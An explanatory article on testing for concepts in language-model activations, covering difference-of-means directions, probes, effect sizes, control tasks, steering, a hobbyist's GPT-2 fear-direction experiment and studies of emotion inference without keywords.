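# Testing for concepts in language-model activations: what probes and activation gaps show

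## Activations, directions and the gap between two sets of texts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work, often search the activations for a concept such as ambition, fear or the passage of time. They collect one set of texts that involve the concept and another set that do not, run both through the model, and compare the activations.

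If the two groups of activations differ, the difference may be the model's representation of the concept. It may also come from a confound, which is another feature that differs between the groups, such as length, topic or a few telltale words. Even a real representation of the concept may not affect what the model writes next. Much of the work is distinguishing these cases. The findings are about information inside a network, and a model can contain information about grief without feeling grief, just as a textbook can.

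In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out to build concept detectors that use little enough computation to run continuously while a model is in use. They tested seven open models from three families on four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy). Their procedure is close to the standard one, and most of its steps appear in other studies.

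### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. At this stage the word "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Llama-3-8B, one of the seven models, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

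Each layer computes a result and adds it to the numbers it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total for each token the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of every layer so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. All information passed between layers goes through this stream, so it is the natural place to measure. In most studies of concepts, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token after one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

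It would be convenient if one entry stood for fear and another for time. Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect this: one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single entry of the residual stream is special. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, scaled to length 1, and it serves as a candidate for the axis along which a concept varies. (A concept that runs in a cycle, like the hours on a clock, may not fit on one line.)

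### Two groups of texts, and where to measure

Ideally, the two groups of texts, called the contrast set, differ only in the concept. To approach this, Abdelwahab and colleagues used 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, as templates. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote pairs of new texts based on these passages, one text with the concept and one without. In the ambition set, for example, a line about a woman who wants some girls to understand something became one text about a man who aims to reach a million followers and another about a woman who needs her followers to see a post. GPT-4o then labelled every text using a separate prompt, which the researchers had refined until its labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 labels made by hand. They kept only the pairs in which the two texts received opposite labels. The finished sets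 held between 8,296 and 15,350 texts each.

A text of 40 tokens has 40 activations at every layer, so researchers also have to choose which to use. They usually take the last token's activation, because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, and only the last position can draw on the whole text. The main alternative is to average the activations over all tokens.

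Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both averaging over tokens and using only the last token. In Llama-3-8B, averaging detected ambition more accurately at most layers. It also reached 87% accuracy at layer 0, on the bare embeddings, before any processing by the network. The last token scored close to 50% there, as one would expect from a single word out of context. An average of embeddings records little more than which words a text contains, so vocabulary alone is enough for about 87% accuracy on this contrast set, even though the sentence patterns are matched. The last token's 91% at layer 15 is only about four points higher, which makes it less impressive than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

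In a more informative test with longer texts, the same group generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with only two sentences in each story involving it. The last-token score for ambition rose at those two sentences and fell after them, while a running average over all tokens did not show this pattern. Something in the later layers follows the concept from sentence to sentence in a way that a bag of words does not explain.

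Other researchers choose the token position differently. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with the answer filled in and measured activations at the answer, the only token that differs within a pair. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token by default, but for one model adds a score averaged over every token of the prompt. Researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing the position, and a result at one position may not hold at another.

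### From two averages to a direction

The simplest way to turn a contrast set into a direction is to take the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations of the texts with the concept (μ₁), averages those of the texts without it (μ₀), and subtracts to get Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Dividing Δ by its length ‖Δ‖ gives a direction v of length 1.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model had only two numbers per token and a contrast set had three texts in each group.

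| Group | Activation | Score on v |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (4, 11) | 11.2 |
| With the concept | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| With the concept | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Without it | (1, 7) | 6.2 |
| Without it | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Without it | (1, −3) | −1.8 |

The activations average (4, 6) in the first group and (1, 2) in the second. The difference is Δ = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A text's score is the projection of its activation on v, which is the sum of each entry of the activation times the matching entry of v. For the first text that is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 11 = 11.2. The scores average 7.2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, and the activation gap g is the difference between these averages, 5.0.

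Real studies do the same with thousands of dimensions and more texts. Braun used 250 pairs for each direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 and measured activations at the final token of the prompt. It also warns that people use the name "difference of means" loosely. Some methods with that name take the difference between a single pair of prompts without averaging, and others work on the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream.

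### The gap on the texts that built the direction

In the example g came out equal to the length of Δ, and it had to. The average score of a group is the score of its average activation, so

g = v·μ₁ − v·μ₀ = v·Δ = (Δ·Δ) / ‖Δ‖ = ‖Δ‖.

When a researcher builds v from a set of texts and then scores those same texts, the gap between the two groups' average scores is a length, so it cannot be negative. The group with the concept will therefore score higher on average, or the same if the two average activations are identical, even if the labels are meaningless.

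The effect can be large when there are many dimensions. Suppose we draw two groups of 50 texts from the same source, so that no concept separates them, and each of 4,096 dimensions varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each entry of Δ then has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, so the squared length of Δ is around 4,096 × 0.04 = 164, and g is around 12.8. The scores within each group still have a standard deviation of only about 1, so the two groups would appear almost 13 standard deviations apart by chance. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions than they have, which makes the gap smaller, but g is still guaranteed to be positive.

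Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as using the same data first to choose what to measure and then to test it. The remedy is to score texts that were not used to build v. In the invented model, suppose two new texts with the concept have activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two without it have (2, 2) and (2, 4). On the old v, the first two score 2.6 and 4.2 and the others score 2.8 and 4.4, so the gap is now −0.2. Braun kept 500 test prompts separate from the 250 training pairs for this reason, and Abdelwahab and colleagues divided each dataset into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test.

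### Cohen's d and AUROC

A raw gap of 5 means little without the spread of the scores. Multiplying every activation in a model by ten makes g ten times larger but doesn't change the overlap between the groups. Real models differ in scale by far more than that. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per dimension within each group of texts was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A gap of 5 would be about 50 typical standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a tenth of one in the Gemma model.

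Cohen's d deals with this by dividing the gap g by the within-group standard deviation s, so d = g / s. Here s² is the mean of the two groups' variances. In the example, each group's scores have a standard deviation of 4, so d = 5 / 4 = 1.25.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. In the remaining pair, it scores 3.2 and the text without the concept scores 6.2. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

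When the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the one measure fixes the other. Take a random score from each group and subtract. The result follows a normal distribution with mean g and variance 2s², and the chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(g / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives

AUROC = Φ(d / √2).

| Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
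| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

The formula predicts 0.81 for the invented texts, but the actual value is 0.89, because the formula assumes two normal distributions and the six scores are evenly spaced. It is often more accurate on real data. Austin and Steyerberg (*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, 2012) derived the relation for medical prediction and tested it on 9,298 heart-attack patients, with age as the score and death within 30 days as the label. The formula predicted 0.760, and the actual value was 0.759. In their simulations, it was least accurate for strongly skewed distributions.

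The table also shows that AUROC flattens near the top. Raising d from 3 to 4 greatly improves separation but adds less than 0.02 to AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker saw this effect when they used a linear map to transfer probes from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probes, but only 65–79% when they converted the figures back to d.

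### Trained probes

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations. The usual kind, a logistic probe, computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b, and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A linear probe also defines a direction, which is w divided by its length. *SV-Detect* (2026) compares three ways to find the direction that separates human-written from AI-written text: the normalised difference of means, the weights of a logistic probe, and the main axis of variation among the activation differences within pairs of texts.

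The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a logistic probe also responds to their spread. In the invented example, the second number varies widely within both groups, but the first is always 4 with the concept and 1 without. A logistic probe trained with little restraint on its weights ends up near the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second number. A direction with a smaller gap can separate the groups better. The gap along (1, 0) is 3, against 5 along v, but every text with the concept now scores above every text without it, and the AUROC rises from 0.89 to 1. The first number still separates the groups, 3 against 2, on the four new texts where v failed.

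This happens in real models too. Sadeghi and Becker compared the difference of means with a direction that corrects it for the spread within groups, on two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) in three models from different families. On held-out texts, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, depending on the model and the concept, while the corrected direction had 0.96 to 0.98. They computed the corrected direction from a formula instead of training a classifier. A logistic probe has the same ideal direction when the groups are normally distributed with the same spread, but researchers often have fewer texts than dimensions, and a trained probe can then end up with a different direction. The figures are therefore a good but indirect guide to how much trained probes gain over the difference of means.

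A weak result from a difference of means does not show that the information is missing. A strong result from a probe can also mislead, because training uses any feature that predicts the labels and, with thousands of adjustable weights, can fit accidents of the training texts. Testing on held-out texts exposes those accidents, but not a confound that runs through the whole contrast set. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations before training, which left the probe with 40 weights instead of 4,096. The ambition probe on Llama-3-8B was still at least 75% accurate at the three layers they examined, and accuracy dropped to about 50% when they scrambled the training labels. Both results count against the idea that a large probe had learned to compute ambition instead of finding it in the activations. Neither check tests whether "ambition" is the right name for what the probe found,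 and the group concedes that subtle patterns in the generated texts may still reveal the label.

### Changing the activations

The methods so far only observe activations. To test whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, turning an activation h into h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Ablation removes information from the activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes overwriting a set of activations either with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Using the average is a little easier to justify because zero has no special meaning inside the network. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) includes a narrower version that removes only the part along one direction. In the invented example, this turns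 (4, 11) into (4, 11) − 11.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.72, 2.04), which scores zero on v and keeps the part perpendicular to v.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes it as three runs. The first uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the second uses "The Colosseum is in", and the third repeats the second with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the model becomes more likely to output "Paris", the copied activation carried the information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Neither result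 implies the other. For example, if two components can each produce the behaviour alone, disabling one changes nothing, even though both contribute.

The direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction then shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, though part of that result came from using different texts for probing and for steering. The difference of means is thus often better for steering even though it detects the concept less well, so evidence that a direction works for one use does not show that it works for the other.

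### Questions to put to a gap

An activation gap that a study reports for a concept may not hold on new texts, or on texts from a different source or in a different style from those used to build the direction.

A gap in activations between two sets of texts may come from the concept being tested or from something that accompanies it. Texts about fear, for example, also tend to contain danger, darkness and short sentences, and any of these could produce a gap by itself.

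The information along the direction might affect the model's next word, or it might remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it.

The size of the gap may be hard to compare between models because their activations differ so much in scale. In some models, nearly all activations also point the same way whatever the text, a tendency called anisotropy.

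## A fear direction in GPT-2

In April 2026 a hobbyist posted the results of a small experiment on an online forum. Anthropic had just published a study of emotion directions in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the hobbyist wanted to know whether GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had similar directions. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. This is one person's single experiment on one model, as the experimenter acknowledges. It is a good first case because it includes every step from contrast set to steering and is simple enough to check by hand.

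The experimenter produced 40 pairs of prompts without emotion words, each pairing a fearful situation with a calm one. One pair contrasted the edge of a rooftop with the edge of a meadow, and another contrasted being alone in a parking garage at midnight with being alone in one's living room at sunset. The experimenter took the difference between the mean activations for fearful and calm prompts at each layer as the candidate fear direction, and used ten pairs only for testing. It is unclear from the post whether these ten were among the 40, so the direction may have been computed from 30 pairs or from 40.

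Cohen's d between fearful and calm prompts was between 1.50 and 1.86 at every layer and peaked at layer 7. The two groups did not overlap at any layer on the held-out pairs. The experimenter concluded that GPT-2 has a fear direction.

Steering was less successful. The experimenter added the direction at layer 7, at strengths from −20 to +40, while GPT-2 continued a prompt about whether to confess to reading a roommate's private messages. At +5 the text stayed on topic but drifted into a story of romantic betrayal. At +10 the model repeated a sentence about being confused, and at +15 it repeated one about being angry. Negative strengths made the text incoherent immediately. The experimenter could not tell whether the change from confusion to anger meant anything, since GPT-2 tends to repeat itself whenever something disturbs its activations. The evidence for a fear direction therefore comes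 from the separation between the two groups of prompts.

### Checking the figures against each other

A d of 1.86 and a complete lack of overlap do not sit easily together. For two normal distributions with the same spread, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, give the shared area under the two curves as

overlap = 2Φ(−d / 2).

The overlap is about 35% at d = 1.86, with an AUROC of about 0.91, and 45% at d = 1.50, with an AUROC of 0.86. The averages at layer 11 show the same conflict. The calm prompts averaged around −49 and the fearful ones around +8, a gap of 57. With d between 1.50 and 1.86, the standard deviation within groups must be between 31 and 38, which is large enough for many scores to cross the midpoint between the two averages.

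Scores from overlapping distributions can separate completely in a small sample. Ten fearful and ten calm scores drawn from normal distributions with d = 1.86 do so about 6% of the time, and with d = 1.50 about 2% of the time. Outliers could also explain complete separation with a d this low, because a few extreme scores on the far side of a group widen its spread without bringing it closer to the other group. Without outliers, completely separated groups would normally have a higher d. For example, twenty evenly spaced scores, with the ten fearful ones on top, have a d of 3.3.

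The two results may also come from different data, with d calculated from all the pairs and the lack of overlap observed in the ten held-out pairs. Or the experimenter may have used a different formula for d, since the post doesn't give one. Dividing the gap by the spread of all the scores together, instead of the spread within groups, gives a ratio that hardly exceeds 2 however far apart the groups are. If the experimenter did this, 1.50 and 1.86 would correspond to true values of d of about 2.3 and 5.1, and a lack of overlap would be unsurprising at the strongest layers.

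The formula for computing overlap from d is only a guide. Perugini and colleagues simulated 2,000 pairs of samples per condition and found that the formula's estimates were unbiased when both groups had the same standard deviation, but biased when one group's standard deviation was five times the other's.

The rise and fall of d across the layers, with its peak at layer 7, could also easily be an accident of the sample. The values span only 0.36, while a d of 1.86 has a standard error of about 0.5 with ten texts per group and about 0.27 with 40. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise than these standard errors because every layer processes the same prompts.

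### What noise alone would give

The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, in which meaningless labels produced a large gap, generalises to a formula. With n texts per group and D independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the squared length of Δ is about 2D/n, while the scores within each group still have a standard deviation of about 1, so

d ≈ √(2D / n).

For D = 768, pure noise gives a d of about 6.2 when n = 40 and 7.2 when n = 30, both far above any d in the post.

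On new texts, the expected gap is zero because the direction was fixed beforehand. With ten texts per group, the gap's standard deviation is √(2/10), or about 0.45.

The figure of 6.2 is a rough upper limit, since real activations have fewer effective dimensions. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) gives the extreme case of data along a straight line, which have a dimension of 1 for most purposes, however many coordinates describe them. D in the formula is then replaced by an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the main axes of the data. If GPT-2's activations on these prompts had between 45 and 70 effective dimensions, noise alone would produce a d of 1.5 to 1.9 on the 40 pairs used to compute the direction. The reported values of d are therefore weak evidence unless they come from the held-out pairs, and the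 post also leaves unclear whether they do.

Trained probes can fit noise even more closely. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes "data piling", in which every training example in a class has exactly the same score along some direction. This is possible when the data have more dimensions than examples. Eighty prompts with 768 numbers each meet that condition, so a classifier could separate them perfectly whatever their labels.

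The lack of overlap on the held-out pairs is much better evidence. If the labels were unrelated to the scores and the 20 prompts were otherwise interchangeable, the ten fearful prompts would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of getting the ten highest scores. Testing twelve layers raises that chance to at most about 1 in 15,000. Noise is therefore not a plausible explanation, provided the ten pairs were not used to compute the direction.

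### What held-out pairs leave open

The rooftop and the meadow differ in more than fear, since the rooftop is also high up, dangerous and in a city. The garage and the living room also differ in time of day and familiarity. Most of the fearful situations are probably also more novel and involve more arousal (intensity or alertness), which is also part of excitement.

New pairs written to the same recipe repeat these differences. Suppose fear shifts the average activation by a vector f, and everything else that separates the two groups shifts it by c. Then Δ = f + c, and the expected gap along Δ on new pairs is again the length of f + c. If the model represented nothing about fear, f would be zero, but a held-out test would confirm the remaining gap, the length of c, just as firmly.

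The experimenter saw this problem and wrote that the direction might track arousal or the prominence of a threat instead of fear. Another reason for doubt is that the groups already separate at layer 0, the start of the network, where the activations contain little beyond the words themselves. In the study by Abdelwahab and colleagues, vocabulary was enough to detect ambition with 87% accuracy. Words such as "midnight" and "rooftop" could do the same for fear, even though the most obvious clues, emotion words, were left out.

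*AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as ways in which two sets of prompts often differ by accident, and treats the construction of the contrast set as a central problem for steering. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an almost total confound. The models had to recognise contradictions, and the intended direction was the difference between the mean activations for their successes and their failures. But they nearly always succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment" (the label for a statement that follows from another). The difference would therefore be expected to capture a preference for one label over the other, whether or not it had anything to do with reasoning. One remedy is to balance the successes and failures across the classes,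 so that the label cancels out of the subtraction.

### Control tasks

A probe also needs a standard of comparison, since its score depends on the probe as well as on the activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the same probe a second task whose answers are random. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Nothing in the grammar of a sentence helps with this task, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Their measure is

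selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the control task shows that the large nonlinear probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

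Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess parts of speech without any representation of grammar. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3%, almost the same accuracy as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

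### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task, because a probe can predict a property from activations only if the activations contain information about it. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe researchers can train. They objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also considered the control task odd because it removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it only one tag, so a lookup table is the ideal solution.

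They proposed comparing the activations with a version stripped of context. For parts of speech, the language model BERT gave more information than context-free word embeddings in only five of eleven languages. They also proved, under a mild assumption, that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about such a property as the sentence itself. Finding information about fear in GPT-2's activations is therefore not a discovery, because the prompt already contains it. The interesting question is how easy the information is to extract, and a difference of means at least addresses that, because it is about as simple as a probe can be.

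Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They split a probe's prediction error into three parts:

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels, I(T; R) is the information the activations contain about them, and KL measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions from those activations. A low error can reflect more information or a better probe. But because KL is never negative, a low error on new data guarantees that the activations contain information about the labels, as Pimentel and colleagues maintained. The distinction matters mainly for comparisons, because a layer with less information can still give a lower error if the probe fits it better.

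Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that selectivity and the context-free comparison are nearly equivalent in theory when both use this kind of error. Their experimental evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language. These correlations are weak, though similar to the correlation between two ways of calculating the same criterion.

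A later paper, *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), used the smallest GPT-2, the model in the fear test, to compare ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix to make GPT-2 output the label itself. On a control task with random tags, the prompting method scored 74.5% with the trained GPT-2 and 7.7% with a copy whose weights were random. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's weights as well as the probe's ability to memorise. The control task and the random model also gave conflicting results about which method was better. Prompting had the lowest selectivity, but it also scored lowest on the real task with the random model, which suggests that it learned the least by itself.

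### From words to whole texts

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to adapt them to whole sentences. In the GPT-2 experiment, fear is a property of a whole prompt, and no prompt recurs the way a word does. The usual substitute is to shuffle the labels among the texts and retrain the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this ten times for each probe on small models that processed formal sequences. On a task with two equally common answers, average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%.

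Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe detects fear or a confound such as danger, because it breaks the labels' link with the concept and with every confound. A probe that detects danger would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore overstates what high selectivity shows when it describes it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

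Two papers use stricter controls than simple label shuffling. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, requires a shuffled-label control and also requires activations to do better than the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations will restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning do so more often, so the paper shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The control probe can then use position too, and the real probes' remaining advantage must come from something else. Their AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in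 a Qwen model.

The same method could control for danger in the fear test, but only if some dangerous prompts were calm and some safe ones fearful. Judging from the examples, danger and fear occur together in the 40 pairs.

### Controls missing from the fear test

The experimenter reported none of the following checks, and most would take little extra work.

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
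| Swap the labels at random within pairs and rebuild the direction | How large a gap noise produces with GPT-2's real effective dimensions |
| Score the prompts on random directions | Whether many directions separate them |
| Train a classifier on the words alone | Whether vocabulary is enough |
| Repeat the test on a GPT-2 with random weights | Whether the separation depends on what the model learned |
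| Replace the calm prompts with grief or disgust | Whether the direction tracks unpleasantness in general |
| Replace them with excitement | Whether it tracks arousal |
| Add stage fright, and a roofer at ease on a roof | Whether it tracks physical danger |

Comparisons with other emotions would be the most useful test of whether the direction is specific to fear. Calm is pleasant, safe and low in arousal, so almost any direction related to unpleasantness, danger or intensity will separate it from fear. Anger is also unpleasant and intense, so calling the direction a fear direction would be better justified if it separated fear from anger too. Shuffling the labels is the easiest check, and other researchers have used it to test published scores for probes of test awareness.

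Steering needs its own control. Adding a random direction of the same length at layer 7 would show whether the loops at +10 and +15 are related to fear or occur with any addition of that size. Scoring the text with a separate emotion classifier, as others have done with steered GPT-2 text, would be more neutral than relying on the experimenter's own reading, and testing many prompts would be better than testing one.

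## Grief described without emotion words

The prompts in the GPT-2 experiment avoided emotion words, but an important earlier study did not exclude them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers at which instruct models infer what someone feels. They tested ten models from five families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The texts came from crowd-enVENT, in which people briefly describe an event that made them feel one of twelve emotions, or nothing in particular.

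Each prompt gave two solved examples, such as "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness", and then a new text followed by "Answer:". The model's next token is its label for the text, so Tak and colleagues measured activations at that last colon. Human readers match the writer's own label only about half the time, so the researchers kept only the texts where the model's label matched the writer's, at least 2,700 for each model.

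Linear probes became more accurate through the early layers and levelled off near the middle, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. To test whether the model uses this information, the group copied activations from a text with one emotion (the source) into a run on a text with another. They counted a patch as successful only when the answer changed to the source's emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream never succeeded in the early layers and usually succeeded from about layer 10 onwards. This is partly unavoidable, because near the end of the network the last token's residual stream contains almost everything that decides the answer. Copying only the attention output is more informative, and it worked mainly in layers 9 to 11. When the task was to name a text's first word, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers are not simply where the model handles any question in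 this format.

### The keyword confound

From layer 9, the model's attention at the last token also went to emotionally important words. This could reflect interpretation of the event or just detection of words such as "furious". *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) similarly suggests that emotion classifiers had presumably learned word associations and could not interpret events. To separate the two possibilities, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used texts that convey an emotion without naming it.

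Keeman, a clinical psychologist, overstates the case in saying that every earlier study of this kind used explicit emotion words. Tak and colleagues' examples include "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride) and "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear), neither of which names an emotion. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) describes how the collection they used, crowd-enVENT, was made. Writers completed the sentence "I felt [emotion] when/because...", so they had less need to name the emotion again. Some did so anyway, and Troiano's team masked those words before asking other people to guess the emotions. The collection therefore mixes texts with and without emotion words, and Tak's group did not analyse the two kinds separately.

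Topic is also a confound in these texts. Writers described the same events so often (death and illness for sadness, births and passed exams for joy) that Troiano and colleagues began giving new participants lists of topics to avoid. "Spider" and "night" are among the most frequent nouns in the fear texts, and "degree" and "award" in the pride texts. A probe could predict the emotion from such words even if nobody wrote "afraid" or "proud".

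### Eight emotions, three topics each

Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes covering eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion had three topics, with four vignettes per topic. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with "One plate untouched, the coffee cold". Across from the woman's seat are "his photo and a small urn". Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content.

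The vignettes vary in topic so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the subject. In a fully crossed design, every emotion appears with every topic, so a probe can't infer the emotion from the topic alone. It is unclear whether this design was fully crossed. Keeman lists the topics for grief as bereavement, the destruction of a career and the end of a relationship. A follow-up paper, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), keeps these vignettes in a larger set and lists six topics for all emotions, including financial betrayal and medical failure, but not bereavement. If only the grief vignettes dealt with bereavement, a probe could identify a third of them by topic alone.

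For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from crowd-enVENT, ten for each of eight emotions. Crowd-enVENT has no category for one of the eight, anticipation, and Keeman does not explain how those ten texts were found. The crowd-enVENT texts differ from the vignettes in much more than keywords. They average about 20 words, against 116 for the vignettes. Many people wrote them, in the first person, while one psychologist wrote all the vignettes in the third person. Their topics are also uncontrolled, which may make their emotions easier to guess. Adding "furious" to a rage vignette and changing nothing else would isolate the effect of a keyword much better.

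The six models were the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeman used Tak's prompt format and measured activations at the same colon. Removing the two solved examples from the prompt made almost no difference in Llama-3.2-1B instruct, the only model tested without them.

### Detecting an emotion and naming it

Probes that separated the vignettes from the neutral texts reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the early layers of all six models. The table gives the layer where each model reached 1.000 and the best AUROC for telling the eight emotions apart. The last two columns give the results when Keeman trained an eight-way probe on one kind of text and tested it on the other.

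| Model | Emotional or neutral: layer reaching 1.000 | Eight-way, keyword texts | Eight-way, vignettes | Trained on keyword texts, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on keyword texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-1B base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-8B instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
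| Llama-8B base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-9B instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-9B base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The eight-way score is 4.6–6.6% lower on the vignettes than on the keyword texts in the 1B models, and 1.1–1.9% lower in the 8B and 9B models. The score is an AUROC, so its chance level is 0.5 however many classes there are. Keeman instead uses 12.5%, which is the accuracy of guessing among eight equally common labels. Measured from 0.5, the loss is about 13% of the above-chance score in Llama-1B instruct and about 2% in Gemma-9B base. Most of the information about which emotion a text involves therefore remains without keywords.

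### Transfer between the two kinds of text

The transfer results are some of the study's best evidence. A probe trained on short first-person texts full of emotion words still scored 0.81–0.94 on long third-person vignettes without them. It must have learned something besides the keywords that carries over to texts with a different length, narrator and author. It could still have learned to detect typical situations, such as loss for grief, since some of these appear in both sets.

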